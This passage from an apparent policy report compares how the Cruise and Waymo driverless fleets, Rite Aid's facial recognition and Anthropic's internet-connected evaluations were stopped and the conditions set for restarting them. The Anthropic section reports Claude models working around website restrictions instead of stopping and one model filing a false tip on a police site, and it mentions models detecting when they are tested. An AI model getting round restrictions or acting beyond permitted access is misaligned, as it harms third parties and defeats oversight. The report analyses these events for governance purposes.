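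Waymo could object that the bar makes people less safe because some riders may now take human-driven cars instead. Potter reports that the company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A regulator should count the risk from those human-driven trips. It should also consider road crews, who, unlike riders, didn't choose to use Waymo. The company's figure is an average over all its driving, so it doesn't show how safe its cars are around a crew in a closed lane.

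This case is closest to what this report calls narrowing. It is the only one of the four where a system stopped, restarted after a repair, and had to stop again.

### California's rules on getting a permit back

The DMV used rules that California had adopted on 28 April. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can enforce its rules by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather conditions in which it operates. The DMV's adopted text also lets the department restrict road types and hours of operation, and require a person in the car.

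The department normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit to carry the public. It can act immediately in listed cases, such as an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety. If it suspends a permit immediately because federal regulators have an open recall on the driving system, the suspension covers only the recalled vehicles.

A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. At a hearing on a suspension, the company rightly bears the burden of showing why the suspension shouldn't continue. However, the hearing officer is the DMV's director or a member of its staff.

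A revoked permit in California can be restored, unlike a terminated mission. The DMV must lift a restriction or suspension once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies, and the new rules appear to treat a revocation the same way. The older rule for testing permits, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.46*, clearly allowed the DMV to lift a revocation.

The new rules do contain something like a new validation, but it is for applicants. A company with ordinary-sized cars has to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to carry the public. It also has to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe.

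A company that has a permit and wants to add freeways to it must file an amended application and wait for approval. To get freeways back after a restriction, it only has to submit data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The written rules can therefore require less of a company to regain a permission after a failure than to get it the first time. In Waymo's case, the DMV has made up for this by asking for broad evidence, but it did so by choice. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, notes that the DMV has substantial discretion over permits and that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the main tests for granting or revoking them.

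### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the FTC filed a complaint against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. The system compared shoppers' faces with pictures of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When it reported a match, staff might follow the shopper, search them or call the police. The FTC alleged that the system often matched the wrong person and that Rite Aid had done too little to prevent this. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts across more than 130 stores, all for the same picture.

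Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to an order that banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures it had collected and any models built from them. The FTC had also used this deletion remedy against Everalbum.

Rite Aid had already switched the system off in 2020. The order therefore stopped nothing that was still running, and its practical effect was on any restart. After the five years, Rite Aid could have used a new system only under a written monitoring programme. Among other things, it would have had to:

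- assess the risks to shoppers before installing the system
- test its accuracy before using it and at least once a year afterwards
- train the staff who would act on its alerts
- tell people when it added them to the database, with some exceptions, and investigate their complaints
- stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks

Under the five-year ban, Rite Aid could not use the system on shoppers, whatever arguments it made for bringing it back. The programme required evidence but set no accuracy figure, so Rite Aid could decide what was good enough. The company didn't need the FTC's approval before using a new system, though the FTC could have taken it to court for breaking the order.

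We can't know how well this would have worked at Rite Aid, because the chain closed its last stores in October 2025, about three years before the ban could have ended. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the full sequence: a lasting stop, the destruction of the old models, and new tests for a different system. But the new tests never happened, and the system was not an agent, since it only raised alerts for people to act on.

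### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

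Fortune reported one of these cases in October. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police were more troubled that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable".

The suspension applies even to evaluations in which nothing had gone wrong. That is easier to defend after Anthropic's September assessment, in which models turned out to have internet access despite being told they had none. If a company can't be sure which of its tests are connected, it should disconnect all of them and then check each one from inside its environment. Disconnecting the tests makes them less like real work, so a model may more easily tell that it is being tested.

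No regulator ordered the suspension, so Anthropic can set the conditions for ending it and decide whether it has met them. METR's employee-like access, which Anthropic announced six days later, could let an outsider comment on that decision but not block it.

Anthropic could make a restart more convincing by reconnecting one evaluation at a time, each with a list of permitted websites that the network enforces. It could also plant a harmless false submission on a site it controls and measure how long staff take to notice it. If they took two months again, the connection should stay off.

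The case is relevant because the models in these tests are agents. However, Anthropic removed only one of their permissions and kept the rest of the programme, and it made that change on its own initiative.

### The four cases compared

| | Cruise | Waymo | Rite Aid | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | California DMV | California DMV; Waymo extended the stop to other states | Rite Aid in 2020; the FTC's order then barred a return | Anthropic |
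| Ground | Unsafe driving and a failure to disclose it | Imminent hazard to road crews | False matches that harmed shoppers | Unintended actions on real websites |
| How much stopped | All driving in California without a safety driver | Driverless trips on freeways | Facial recognition for surveillance | Live internet access in internal evaluations |
| What a restart requires | Correcting the deficiencies | Evidence on construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations | Five years' wait, then tests and monitoring | Anthropic can set its own conditions |
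| Who judges | The DMV | The DMV | Rite Aid, with the FTC able to enforce | Anthropic |
| How long | 413 days until GM gave up | No date set in November 2026 | At least five years | No deadline from outside |
| Result | Permits never restored | The July restart failed; the DMV has to decide on the next | Company closed before the ban ended | Suspension announced on 9 October 2026 |
| Nearest equivalent for a mission | Suspension that became permanent in practice | Narrowing | Termination with conditions for a successor | Narrowing |

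**Scope.** The DMV's limit on Cruise fit the evidence well, because the doubt was about what the cars did with nobody at the wheel. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways fits the evidence less exactly, because city streets also have construction zones and police cars, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars have failed to yield to school buses in Austin. The restriction makes sense mainly because a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed can do much more harm. A company that narrows an agent's mission should check whether the fault could also appear in the work the agent still does. For example, if the invoice agent hides mismatches, barring it from large invoices would limit the damage but wouldn't fix the fault.

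**Conditions stated in advance.** Before either car company failed, California already required a company to correct whatever led to a stop. The DMV added the particulars afterwards. Both the general condition and the particulars have to be clear enough to use. Waymo and the public at least know which abilities the cars have to demonstrate, though not how many clean trials would be enough. Rite Aid's conditions were the most detailed, and they were the easiest for outsiders to check because the FTC published them. But the FTC could hardly specify what tests should look for in a system that nobody had designed yet.

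The DMV is independent of the car companies it judges, a clear advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. But the same department orders the stop, sets the conditions, hears the objection and decides on the restart.

Independence also doesn't help a judge who sees only what the operator provides, as the DMV found with Cruise's video. California's rules now require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form nobody can alter, and require companies to keep it for three years. But in the Cruise accident, the movement that mattered came after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but it has to know there is something to ask for.
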